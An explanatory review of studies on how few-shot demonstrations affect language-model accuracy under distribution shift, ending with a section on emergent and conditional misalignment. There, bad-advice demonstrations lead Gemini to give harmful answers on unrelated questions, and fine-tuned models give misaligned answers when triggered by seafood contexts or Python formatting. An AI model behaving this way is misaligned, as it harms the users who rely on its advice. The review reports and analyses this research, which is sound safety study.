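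The edits also changed the label counts, not only the style of the demonstrations. Because they reverse the sentiment, a prompt with 20 positive and 12 negative demonstrations becomes one with 12 positive and 20 negative. Models tend to favor the label that appears most often in the prompt, as Bodner notes, so part of the effect could come from this change.

Another possible cause is that the model copies the label of the most similar demonstration. An edited sentence can differ from an ordinary one by a single word and have the opposite label, so copying will often give the wrong answer on a mismatched query, whatever the model has inferred about the distribution. Consistent with this, a further test by Qiu and colleagues found that accuracy fell less at low edit ratios when the edited sentences looked less like the originals.

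But similar sentences with opposite labels can also help a model. In a separate experiment, *DecodingTrust* took each test input, edited it just enough to change its correct label, and used the result as the only demonstration. On one version of the main task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 74% to 90%, while GPT-4's stayed about the same, going from 90% to 89%. Both models improved on four grammar tasks, and GPT-3.5 went from 55% to 100% at detecting whether a sentence contains an adjective.

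That last score may overstate the model's ability. The task has only two labels, and the demonstration was chosen to have the opposite label from the query, so a model could be right every time by giving the label that the demonstration doesn't have. That strategy is less reliable on the sentence-pair task, which has three labels.

### Logic and mathematics problems

In the other two tasks, Qiu and colleagues made edits that leave the answer unchanged, which removes the problem of altered labels. For logic, they used ProverQA, a set of problems in which the model must judge from given facts whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. They added distracting facts to the demonstrations and shuffled the premises. If a demonstration said that Alice is a famous musician, the edited version might add that Bob is one too. Each prompt contained eight demonstrations with worked reasoning, and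 the scores are averages over five runs.

On easy problems the edits cost less than a point. The hard problems require more steps of reasoning, and there the losses were larger:

| Accuracy on hard logic problems | No demonstrations | 8 ordinary | 8 edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3% | 75.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5% | 74.5% | 67.6% |
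| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3% | 75.2% | 71.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 71.5% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0% | 87.1% | 86.6% |

For most of the older models, edited demonstrations were worse than ordinary ones but still much better than none. Llama-3.1-70B lost about 5 of the 17 points it had gained from ordinary demonstrations. Only Llama-3.1-8B gained accuracy from ordinary demonstrations but lost a little from edited ones. For Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-9B, even ordinary demonstrations lowered accuracy a little, and the edits roughly doubled the loss.

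The mathematics test added irrelevant numbers to word problems, such as the marbles' weight in a question about how many there were. It used 16 demonstrations, ten runs and only the Llama-2 models, from 2023. On complex problems, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2% when all demonstrations had irrelevant numbers, while the 13B and 70B models did not lose accuracy. On simple problems, the 7B model lost 9 points and the 70B model lost 6, but the 13B model improved slightly.

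Given these tests, the sentiment results look like an extreme case. When the edits did not change the answers, only Llama-2-7B lost more than 10 points, and only on the complex mathematics problems.

### Contextual evidence shift

Qiu and colleagues explain their results as a shift in the evidence that the prompt provides. Let P₀ be the distribution of ordinary demonstrations and P₁ the distribution of edited ones. Both follow the same rule g, so only the inputs differ in kind. If a share ρ of the demonstrations is edited, they describe the evidence in the prompt as coming from the mixture

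(1 − ρ)P₀ + ρP₁

If 8 of 32 demonstrations are edited, ρ is 0.25. In this account, the model uses the demonstrations to infer the task, what inputs to expect, which features matter and how to treat distractions. If a negation reverses the sentiment in most of the demonstrations, the model may treat the reversal as part of the rule and apply it to a review that has no negation.

A model need not give all demonstrations equal weight. Qiu and colleagues write m for the share of the total weight that falls on edited demonstrations. Suppose 8 of 32 demonstrations are edited and each counts three times as much as an ordinary one. The edited ones then have a weight of 24, as do the 24 ordinary ones, so m is 0.5 although ρ is only 0.25. If an edited demonstration has weight w, removing it changes m slightly, which gives an approximate formula for its utility:

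utility ≈ −[w(1 − m) / (1 − w)] × (the rate at which error rises with m)

The bracket is never negative, so the sign of the utility depends on the last term. Error should rise with m for ordinary queries, where edited demonstrations have negative utility, and fall with m for edited queries, where the same demonstrations have positive utility. These predictions match the results for most of the models.

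If all the demonstrations are edited, m is 1 and the formula gives each of them a utility of zero, because removing one leaves the mixture unchanged. Yet the measured losses are largest in this case. The account describes how the composition of the evidence matters, but it would have to be extended to describe the effect of the amount of evidence.

The weights are also hard to determine. Edited demonstrations hurt Llama-2-7B more when they were close to the query than when they were in random positions. With 28 edits, it scored 58.1% when they came last and 72.9% when they were scattered. The paper takes this as a sign that smaller models rely heavily on recent text. But Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 97.1% when 24 edits came last and 83.4% when they came first. Different weights for different models would explain both results, but nobody has measured the weights independently,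 so this explanation does not predict which pattern a new model will show. Qiu and colleagues call it an explanatory abstraction rather than a complete account of the mechanism.

Similarity search would not reliably filter out such demonstrations, because a negation changes the meaning of a sentence but few of its words. The researchers used a standard search method to rank the ordinary and the edited reviews by word overlap with each query, and the two lists of the top eight shared 93% of their entries on average.

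### When more demonstrations make it worse

Edits made for an experiment may not resemble the mismatches that occur in practice. *On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification* (Hatanpää, Smith and Kumar, 2025, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML) studied three more realistic mismatches, in which the test texts came from a different domain than the demonstrations, were in a different dialect, or had been written to fool a model. Across several text-classification tasks and six families of open models, accuracy was significantly lower than when demonstrations and test texts came from the same distribution.

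Accuracy also fell as the number of demonstrations rose. The paper calls the two "inversely proportional", though it is unlikely that doubling the demonstrations literally halves the accuracy. The direction matters most, because people usually add demonstrations to improve accuracy. The mixture account does not explain this decline. If every demonstration comes from the wrong source, ρ is 1 whether there are 2 or 20, so the mixture stays the same while accuracy falls.

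Hatanpää and colleagues propose replacing the demonstrations with a description of the target distribution. A prompt for the Shakespearean reviews might read, "The following film review is in Elizabethan English. Is it positive or negative?" These prompts matched the accuracy of few-shot prompts with demonstrations from the right domain.

The one-line description recovered so much accuracy that it also suggests the difficulty of the texts was not the only cause of the original drop. Texts in an unfamiliar dialect, or texts written to fool a model, may simply be harder, which would lower accuracy whatever the demonstrations were. Adding a description requires someone to know how the queries will differ. The shop with the kettle reviews could describe delivery complaints in its prompt only after it had seen some.

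### Stronger models

Many of the models in these tests are small or old, and stronger ones may not show the effect. The sentiment results support this possibility. With all 32 demonstrations edited, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, the largest models tested from the two newest families, lost less than a point on ordinary queries.

Larger models do not always lose less accuracy. Llama-2-70B lost 12 points in the same test, while Llama-2-13B lost 3. On the hard logic problems, Llama-3.1-70B lost 5.3 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.9. The paper reports these as relative losses of 7.1% and 10.2%, which make the larger model look more robust because it started from a higher score. The newer families lost less than two points on those problems at every size, though their smallest models had little accuracy to lose. On problems of medium difficulty, Gemma-4-2B lost 6 points and Gemma-4-4B lost 4.

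A model can also seem unharmed by demonstrations if it is tested only on easy queries. Qwen2.5-32B scored 100% on ordinary queries, whether its demonstrations were ordinary, edited or absent. On edited queries, however, ordinary demonstrations lowered its accuracy to 37.3%, from 79.1% with no demonstrations. Qwen3.5-9B, released in 2026, lost 38 points in the same way. The two largest new models were not harmed on either kind of query, and ordinary demonstrations raised their accuracy on the edited ones.

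Reports that demonstrations barely affect the strongest models do not show that mismatched demonstrations would be harmless. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) found that four demonstrations typically improved GPT-5.2's text-classification scores by 1% to 3%. The much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%, but lost about 4% on one task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5 had to predict which of two research ideas would work better. Three demonstrations changed its accuracy by less than a point, raising it at the lowest reasoning setting and lowering it at the two higher ones. Neither study set out to mismatch its demonstrations and queries.

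*GRAD* (2025), which compares both model size and dataset similarity, trains a model to write demonstrations for other models. On datasets unlike its training data, smaller models did better without these demonstrations, while a 14-billion-parameter model improved considerably on similar datasets. This matches the pattern in Qiu and colleagues, but a model wrote the demonstrations, so some may have been wrong.

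Demonstrations can still lower accuracy in newer models. *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning on real-world problems with altered rules and swapped symbols, found that few-shot prompts consistently lowered accuracy in a range of popular models. It suggests that the models were unfamiliar with this way of prompting, but does not establish the cause.

Bodner gives a clearer case from November 2026. Retrieved demonstrations with correct labels raised Jev's accuracy on new test items by 7.7 points and helped four of six other hosted models, but lowered the accuracy of another, Decider Flash, by 14.5 points. The demonstrations came from the same datasets as the queries, so this loss occurred without a deliberate distribution shift.

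Bodner also tested a shift that many users will face, with consumer complaints from one year as queries and complaints from the year before as demonstrations. Jev gained 0.05 points in one test and 2.6 in another, compared with 5.9 to 11.2 points when the pool had equal numbers of examples for each label. The older complaints did no harm on average, but they helped much less. Their age may not be the only reason, because the complaint pools also had a less even mix of labels.

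## When demonstrations from another domain help

Demonstrations from another domain can still raise accuracy if they have something in common with the query that helps the model answer it. If the query is a film review, two kettle reviews labelled "Positive" and "Negative" have the same label set and answer format (one word after "Sentiment:"). A solved arithmetic problem shares neither with a logic puzzle, but both may have the same reasoning structure, such as a chain in which each conclusion is the premise of the next. Demonstrations can also show how to use the context. For example, they might show that the answer depends on a list of facts earlier in the prompt, even though the list is different in every prompt.

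Most experiments change several of these at once, so a rise in accuracy does not by itself reveal its cause.

### Answer format and the choice of baseline

*From Source Bias to Target Evidence* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenFlamingo, a 2023 model that answers questions about images. The questions came from five datasets: everyday photographs (VQAv2), counting objects (Number), often blurry photographs taken by visually impaired people (VizWiz), questions that require outside knowledge (OK-VQA) and medical slides (PathVQA).

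Each few-shot prompt had four demonstrations. Average accuracy was 13.52% with no demonstrations and 25.52% with labelled examples from one of the other collections. It was 34.42% with examples from the query's own collection whose answers a model had guessed, and about 40.7% with labelled examples from that same collection.

| Query collection | No demonstrations | Worst other collection | Best other collection | Own collection, guessed answers | Own collection, correct answers |
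|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 15.0% | 26.4% | 42.2% | 42.5% | 47.9% |
| Number | 22.4% | 33.4% | 37.0% | 40.7% | 45.9% |
| VizWiz | 8.4% | 11.4% | 20.0% | 28.1% | 37.0% |
| OK-VQA | 11.7% | 19.5% | 28.1% | 32.4% | 35.7% |
| PathVQA | 10.2% | 9.0% | 27.0% | 28.4% | 37.1% |

The shifted demonstrations nearly doubled average accuracy compared with an empty prompt, but accuracy was 15 points lower than with labelled examples from the right collection. If a developer has only unlabelled images from the right collection, using them as demonstrations with the model's own predicted answers would also be about 9 points more accurate than using the shifted demonstrations.

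The zero-shot baseline is also unusually weak. The prompt contained the image, the question and the word "Answer", but did not ask for a short answer, and answers had to match a reference to score. A model that answered "How many zebras are standing in the grass?" with a correct full sentence would score zero. Zhang and colleagues note that zero-shot answers were more prone to inconsistent formats. Four demonstrations with short answers on any subject could fix this, so part of the 12-point gain probably comes from format alone.

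The results for the medical slides fit this explanation. The most useful demonstrations from outside the collection were counting questions, at 27.0%, compared with 20.1% for general questions about photographs. The counting questions involved tasks such as counting zebras, which have little to do with diagnosing tissue.

VizWiz demonstrations lowered accuracy on the slides to slightly below the zero-shot score. This was the only loss among the 20 pairs of different collections. Many VizWiz photographs are too poor for anyone to answer the question, so the model may have learned to reply "unanswerable" too often. If so, the right format did not make up for the wrong set of answers, but the study does not test this explanation.

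### Worked reasoning from another subject

Format is less likely to explain a gain from demonstrations when the zero-shot prompt already specifies it. In *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues used prompts that all instructed the model to reason step by step and then give its final answer on a new line in a fixed form. The queries came from six reasoning tests: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), AR-LSAT (puzzles from law school admission tests), and ProntoQA, FOLIO, ProofWriter and LogicalDeduction (logical deduction). Five of the six also supplied demonstrations for the other tests, which gave 25 pairs of source and target.

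The researchers tested 12 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and chose demonstrations in three ways. BM25 ranks examples by the words they share with the query. Embedding search compares lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. ConE reorders the search results by an entropy measure of how informative each demonstration is. The table shows the change from zero-shot accuracy, in percentage points, for Gemma3-27B with embedding search.

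| Source of demonstrations | ProntoQA | FOLIO | ProofWriter | LogicalDeduction | AR-LSAT | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | – | +5.9 | +5.2 | +10.3 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| FOLIO | +0.6 | – | +5.8 | +8.3 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| ProofWriter | +1.4 | +7.4 | – | +12.3 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| LogicalDeduction | +0.8 | +2.5 | +2.8 | – | +3.9 | −0.1 |
| GSM8K | −0.8 | +2.5 | −0.5 | +8.3 | −0.9 | – |

Demonstrations from every source raised accuracy on LogicalDeduction by at least 8 points. Mathematics problems helped even though their answers are numbers and LogicalDeduction's are letters, so a shared label set cannot explain that gain. On GSM8K, where the model already scored 93%, demonstrations made almost no difference.

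Some of the smaller gains may be noise. Zero-shot prompts contain no demonstrations, so zero-shot accuracy should be the same whichever dataset the demonstrations come from, but the published scores imply zero-shot accuracies on AR-LSAT from 34.8% to 40.0%. The FOLIO demonstrations, credited with a gain of 2.2 points, brought the model to 37.0%, which is below the 40.0% baseline. For LogicalDeduction, the implied baselines differ by only one point, so those gains are much more reliable.

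### The absorption threshold

Smaller models benefited less. With embedding search, Gemma3-4B lost accuracy in 13 of the 25 pairs, while Gemma3-27B lost accuracy in 5, mostly by less than a point. Liu, Li and colleagues call this an "example absorption threshold", beyond which transfer is more likely to be positive and additional demonstrations bring larger gains.

The paper defines the threshold mainly by model size and, despite the name, does not give a minimum number of examples. It reports that accuracy tended to rise with the number of demonstrations in models with 12 to 32 billion parameters, and that the relationship was close to zero or negative in models with 3 to 7 billion. But it also lists Gemma3-12B among the smaller models that responded erratically to more demonstrations. The results are better evidence for a trend with model size than for a sharp threshold.

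### Repaired reasoning

To find out why the demonstrations helped, the researchers collected LogicalDeduction questions that Gemma3-27B had answered wrongly without demonstrations and correctly with them. In one example, the model's zero-shot reasoning left out an intermediate step. When the prompt included a solved problem with a similar chain of steps, the model included the missing step and answered correctly.

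They then used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to classify the reasoning in the questions and demonstrations by its structure, such as a simple chain, a branching structure, or one in which a condition blocks a conclusion. For simple-chain questions, they report a "repair ratio" of 53% to 66% with embedding search, but only 18% to 26% with BM25. They conclude that the gains came from demonstrations with a compatible structure, which repaired the model's reasoning.

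This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Both search methods returned mostly simple chains, so a match between a question and its demonstration could be a coincidence. The analysis also covers only questions whose answers the demonstrations corrected. If the questions that were still answered incorrectly had equally compatible demonstrations, structure would not explain the difference. The ratios given in the text are all multiples of 1/38 after rounding, which suggests they are based on a few dozen questions. The paper describes its notion of repair as heuristic.

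A carefully worked solution might also lead the model to write out more steps, whatever its reasoning structure. A better test would compare demonstrations with the same subject and length but different reasoning structures.

### Solved puzzles from other worlds

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, September 2026) controls more tightly what the demonstrations and query have in common. Its basic puzzle places 16 fruits on a hidden four-by-four grid. The prompt lists 48 to 80 fruits, with repeats, in the order that a random walk visits them, moving one step at a time. It then gives six pairs of fruits, with the second always two places to the right of the first, and asks for the fruit two places to the right of another one. To answer, the model has to work out the grid's layout from the walk and the rule from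 the pairs.

A demonstration in this study is an entire solved puzzle, with its own walk, pairs, question and answer. The fruits have different positions in each puzzle, so the model cannot copy an answer from one to the next. "Zero-shot" means the prompt contains no solved puzzles, but the query still includes its own six pairs.

Matsutani and colleagues found that accuracy on map puzzles rose above the zero-shot level even when no demonstration had the same shape of map as the query. The five shapes were three rectangular grids, a triangular grid and a torus, which is a grid whose opposite edges connect. In the main experiment, all the puzzles in a prompt used the same shape. In a harder version, the demonstrations came only from shapes other than the query's. They tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using 0 to 32 demonstrations and 300 queries per shape.

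The puzzles have the same task and layout, so the demonstrations could teach the model to build a map from the walk and use it to answer. They could also teach a shortcut that doesn't require a map. In a four-by-four puzzle, the six pairs and the question include 13 different fruits, none of which can be the answer. A model that learns to avoid them has three left to choose from, which raises its chance of guessing correctly from 6% to 33%.

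To measure the shortcut, the researchers shuffled the query's walk, which removes most of the information about the map. The Qwen3 models did almost as well as before, so elimination probably explains much of their improvement. It does not explain all of it, because when models chose one of the three remaining fruits, they were right more often than the one third expected from guessing. Three closed models also did clearly worse when the walk was shuffled. One of them, GPT-6.1-Terra, scored more than 80% with 32 demonstrations and an intact walk. These tests used demonstrations with the same shape as the query, so they do not measure how much elimination contributed when the shapes differed.

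The content of the demonstrations mattered too. Accuracy was much lower when the researchers removed the walks, removed the pairs, or replaced the answers in the pairs with random fruits. In a separate analysis, they found that demonstrations moved the query's hidden states in a consistent direction, which they call a "shot vector".

Matsutani and colleagues found similar improvements in less artificial tasks. In Mind2Web, where a model chooses the next action on a web page, demonstrations from other websites raised the success rate. In ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles, demonstrations from puzzles with different rules raised the share of grid cells that the models filled in correctly. However, copying the input grid unchanged gets 51% of cells right on the first version of ARC-AGI and 57% on the second, so a higher share does not necessarily mean that the models solved more puzzles.

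### When the parts do not help with the whole

Demonstrations can share exactly the right skills with a query and still lower accuracy. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, used tasks that combine two simple operations. In one, an asterisk means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign means "swap the two words":

```
* Dry Lie        → Wet Stand
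Sad Less #       → Less Sad
* Rich Humble #  → Proud Poor
```

The first two lines demonstrate the separate skills, and the third is a composite example that uses both. The researchers gave 12 open models between 2 and 30 examples of each skill and up to 10 composite examples, in random order. All the queries were composite.

Adding composite examples raised accuracy, but adding examples of the separate skills usually lowered it. For Llama-13B, average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples per skill rose from 2 to 30. This result compares more skill examples with fewer, so it does not show that having them is worse than having none.

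One possible reason, suggested by the models' mistakes, is that they matched the query to the examples mainly by its symbols. They often performed only one of the two operations, and with more "opposite" examples, they more often replaced the words without swapping them. When the researchers used different symbols in the composite examples and queries, adding more single-skill examples made little difference.

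Showing the intermediate result in the composite examples did not solve the problem. With 30 examples of each skill and two composite examples, it raised average accuracy in seven models and lowered it in five. A more explicit format worked better. It numbered the stages of every example and put question marks where a stage was missing:

```
Step1: * Dry Lie, Step2: Wet Stand, Step3: ???
Step1: ???, Step2: Sad Less #, Step3: Less Sad
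```

This format raised accuracy over the original prompts for 11 of the 12 models, including from 71.2% to 87.5% for Mistral's 8x7B model. The examples demonstrated the same skills as before but also showed where to use each one.

A mathematical argument in the paper explains why this information is valuable. Suppose there are H possible skills and a task uses T of them in order. A learner that treats the task as a single rule has to choose among H^T combinations, and the number of composite examples it needs grows with

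T × ln H

If the learner knows which step each example belongs to, and the composite examples include the intermediate results, the number it needs for each step grows only with

ln H + ln T

With 100 possible skills and ten steps, the first expression is about 46 and the second about 7, leaving out the terms for acceptable error and risk of failure. The paper also proves that a learner that cannot distinguish the kinds of example must do badly on some composite tasks. These results concern what a learner could achieve in principle, and they don't establish that a language model uses either method.

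Liu, Xu and colleagues did not test the most powerful models of the time, such as GPT-5, which may be better at recognising how the skills fit together.

### Choosing demonstrations without labelled target examples

The shop with the kettle reviews may have thousands of delivery complaints but no labels for them. Machine-learning researchers call this problem domain adaptation, where the labels come from one domain (the source) and the system has to work in another (the target). If the shop doesn't retrain the model, it has to adapt through its choice of demonstrations.

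Choosing demonstrations from another domain by shared words is risky. Liu, Li and colleagues gave Gemma3-4B examples from LogicalDeduction before testing it on ProntoQA. Accuracy fell by 27.6 points when they selected the examples with BM25, which matches words, and by 2.4 points when they used embedding search. The larger Gemma3-27B gained 0.8 points with either method, so a poor choice of demonstrations may matter less for a stronger model.

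A companion study from largely the same team, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective In-context Cross-domain Knowledge Transfer via Domain-invariant-neurons-based Retrieval*, searches by the model's own hidden states. It uses only "domain-invariant neurons", which are positions in the hidden state that respond similarly to source and target texts. For each neuron, it computes a standardised score in each domain:

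z = (average activation in the domain − average over both domains) / standard deviation over both domains

The method keeps a neuron if both its scores are above a threshold or both are below the negative of that threshold. It then finds source examples whose activations on these neurons resemble the query's, favours a varied selection, and puts two of them in the prompt.

Taken literally, this rule would never select a neuron. The joint average always lies between the two domain averages, so the two scores cannot both exceed a positive threshold. For example, if a neuron averages 2 on mathematics and 4 on logic, with equally many texts of each kind, its joint average is 3, so one score is negative and the other positive. The experiments must have used some other calculation, and their results are evidence for that version of the method.

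The most informative results come from using GSM8K math problems as demonstrations for FOLIO logic questions. As a control, Yan and colleagues also searched with randomly chosen neurons.

| Accuracy on FOLIO | No demonstrations | Random neurons | Domain-invariant neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 56.3% | 60.3% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.8% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4% | 68.8% | 70.7% |
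| Qwen3-8B | 81.7% | 84.0% | 85.5% |

For LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, random neurons produced more than half of the gain over zero-shot. Choosing the neurons added another 1.5 to 3.3 points across the four models. LLaMA-3.1-8B gained the most, even though it is smaller than the models for which the earlier study reported reliable transfer. This is another reason to doubt a sharp threshold.

In the nine models tested, the method raised average accuracy across four pairs of tasks by 0.4 to 2.0 points over zero-shot prompting. Its advantage over other search methods is less certain, because the paper lists identical scores for two supposedly different methods, X-ICL and Set-BSR, in all nine models.

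Yan and colleagues also removed the selected neurons from LLaMA-3.1-8B, one layer at a time. In most of the last six layers, this raised the model's perplexity on source texts by 5% to 8%, much more than removing the same number of random neurons. The selected neurons therefore matter for predicting text, but the test does not show that they represent reasoning structure. The method tends to select neurons with extreme scores, and such neurons may be important for many purposes.

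Choosing demonstrations by similarity can also work poorly even when similarity is based on more than shared words. In the image experiments, Zhang and colleagues measured how much OpenFlamingo's output changed when they replaced the query's image with a black one. The image affected the output less as they used more demonstrations chosen by similarity to the query. When the demonstrations came from the same collection as the query, accuracy stayed about the same, presumably because patterns in the questions and answers still helped predict the correct answer. With demonstrations from another collection, those patterns could mislead the model, and accuracy often fell.

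Their alternative is to keep a demonstration only if it makes the model's preferred answer more probable for the right reasons. The score is

log p(answer with the demonstration and the image) − the larger of log p(answer with the demonstration and a black image) and log p(answer with a typical source example and the image)

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The score is log 0.6 − log 0.3, or about 0.69, so the method keeps the demonstration. If the probability were also 0.6 with a black image, the score would be zero and the method would reject it, because the answer would not depend on what the image showed.

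The full method also adds target examples to the prompt when the model has labelled them confidently and consistently. About 74% of these labels were correct. Over all 25 pairs of collections, including those with the same source and target, the method's average accuracy was 32.6%, compared with 30.6% for the best similarity search and 28.6% for ordinary source demonstrations.

Better selection therefore helped less than going from no demonstrations to shifted ones. The shifted demonstrations also helped label the target data. When Zhang and colleagues generated the initial labels without demonstrations, the full method's average accuracy fell from 32.6% to 20.7%.

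## When narrow demonstrations change behaviour on unrelated questions

Demonstrations can affect the tone, values and honesty of an answer as well as its accuracy. Suppose a prompt contains eight questions about money, each followed by reckless advice, and then a question about loneliness after a move abroad. The last question has no single correct answer and is unrelated to money, but the model may answer it with reckless advice too.

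Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for bad behaviour that spreads from one narrow subject to unrelated ones. They first saw it after fine-tuning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how models fine-tuned to write insecure code went on to lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. Afonin and colleagues later found that examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without changing the model's weights, according to *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

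### Eight pieces of bad advice

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the in-context version on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each of two subjects, risky investments and extreme sports, they drew ten separate sets of eight questions with bad answers. They put each set in front of 64 test questions. For comparison, they also presented the same bad answers to the model as document excerpts, without the original questions.

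Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence.

| Share of misaligned answers | Advice as demonstrations | Same advice as documents |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, all 64 questions | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Finance, 35 unrelated questions | 28.6% | 1.1% |
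| Sports, all 64 questions | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| Sports, 35 unrelated questions | 31.4% | 1.4% |

None of the 35 unrelated questions is close to money, physical risk, health or crime, so the effect is not limited to bad financial advice on questions about money. The effect varied with the eight examples in the prompt, and the gap between demonstrations and documents ranged from 11 to 41 percentage points across the ten finance sets.

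Two people labelled 320 answers without knowing which prompt had produced each one. They found misalignment in 31% of the answers after finance demonstrations and 26% after sports demonstrations, close to the model judge's 28% and 26%, so the effect is unlikely to be an artefact of the judge.

However, a single rate gives little information about what has changed. In one published example, Gemini advised the lonely person to cut off all contact with friends and family back home. This answer applies the recklessness of the demonstrations to a new subject, which need not involve any change in values. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately in fine-tuned models and found that models with similar overall rates could have very different profiles. The same may be true of models given bad demonstrations.

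The demonstrations need not contain harmful advice. Liu, Wang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with one set of examples containing false factual claims. With these examples in the prompt, 16% of Gemini's coherent answers were misaligned, compared with none when the prompt had no examples.

### Models that resist

Other models showed a much weaker effect or none:

| Model | Subject of the examples | As demonstrations | As documents | Answers per condition |
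|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | Finance | 10.9% | 0% | 128 |
| Grok 4.1 | False claims | 12.5% | 0% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Finance | 1.6% | 0.8% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | False claims | 6.2% | 0% | 128 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.5 | Either | 0% | 0% | 32 |

The zeros in the last row are based on few answers. If a model's true rate were 9%, 32 independent answers would include no misaligned ones about 5% of the time, so the test could have missed an effect the size of Kimi's, though not one the size of Gemini's. Seven open models from the Qwen and Mistral families also showed no consistent difference between demonstrations and documents with up to 128 examples. Most of these models refused or became incoherent.

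Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reports a more precise null result. Kaplan showed Qwen3.5-9B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, 100 exchanges containing harmful medical advice before questions that test whether a model seeks more resources or access than its task needs. The model's share of aligned answers was within one percentage point of its share after 100 exchanges with correct advice, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points.

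The harmful exchanges did have some effect. After them, the model ran out of tokens before answering 55 of 790 test questions, which never happened after the correct advice. For 75% of questions, its reasoning also mentioned that it was being tested, compared with 39% after the correct advice.

This result may not extend to other settings. Medical advice had little effect even on Gemini, where it produced 4.7% misaligned answers. Reasoning can also mask a change. When Kaplan fine-tuned the same Qwen model entirely on harmful medical advice, the share of aligned answers fell by 12 points with reasoning on and 43 points with reasoning off. Kaplan tested the in-context examples only with reasoning on.

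### A character, a pattern or an instruction

Three explanations of the in-context effect are in circulation, and they make somewhat different predictions.

The model may infer a character from the demonstrations. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model simulates many characters and that an AI assistant is one of them. To predict the effect of training on an answer, they ask what sort of character would give it. Somebody who gives reckless financial advice is probably reckless about other things. Most of their evidence concerns fine-tuning, but they write that changes made through in-context learning also often act through the model's internal representations of character. If so, describing a bad character should change behaviour as much as giving examples does, and the effect should disappear when the prompt supplies an innocent reason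 for the bad answers.

Alternatively, the model may simply be continuing a pattern. Every question so far in the prompt has a bad answer, so another bad answer is likely to come next. If so, the prompt's layout should matter a great deal, and the effect should weaken as the query looks less like the demonstrations.

The third view is that the demonstrations act as an unstated instruction to answer in the same way. If this is right, explicitly asking the model to do so should strengthen the effect, no matter who wrote the bad answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a similar explanation from Afonin and colleagues, in which the model has to trade off safety against following its context.

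To separate these possibilities, Liu, Wang and colleagues presented the same eight pieces of financial advice to Gemini in several ways.

| Presentation of the bad advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's earlier answers | 3.9% |
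| The same log, with a request to continue in that manner | 52.3% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in that manner | 68.0% |

The labelled questions and answers kept the question-and-answer layout but had almost no effect, which is evidence against the model simply copying the layout. The character explanation fits this result well, because a label such as "negative example" means that the bad answers are not evidence about the assistant. It fits the log result less well, because a record of an assistant's own reckless answers should be good evidence of a reckless character, yet only 3.9% of answers were misaligned until the prompt included an instruction to continue.

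The large effect of that request favours the instruction explanation. Harmless documents with the same request produced no misaligned answers, so the request is not harmful in itself. A description of a misaligned character, with no examples, produced 69% misaligned answers. That fits the character explanation, but it also fits the instruction explanation, because a description of how to behave is an instruction.

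Another experiment compared bad answers in the assistant's own earlier turns with the same answers returned by an external tool. In both cases, the user then asked the model to continue in the same way. With the finance examples, Gemini gave misaligned answers 52% of the time after its own turns and 45% after the tool's output, as the instruction explanation predicts. Grok's rates were 35% and 1%, which fits the character explanation better because a tool's output isn't evidence of the assistant's character. However, training a model to distrust tool outputs would have the same result. The correct explanation may also differ between models.

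In the open model gpt-oss-20B, Liu, Wang and colleagues found a direction in the hidden states that tracked the combination of harmful content and a request to continue. Pushing the hidden states along that direction did not make the model misaligned, so the direction may be only a by-product. The researchers do not claim to have found the mechanism.

### Conditional misalignment after fine-tuning

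A prompt can also bring out bad behaviour that a model learned earlier. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of eight questions. But when the questions were set on a fishing trip, at a seafood dinner or in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers to three of the questions, at rates between 1.4% and 8.7%.

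The effect was larger for code. After fine-tuning on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22% of the time when the system prompt included an instruction to format its answer as Python code. Without that instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture.

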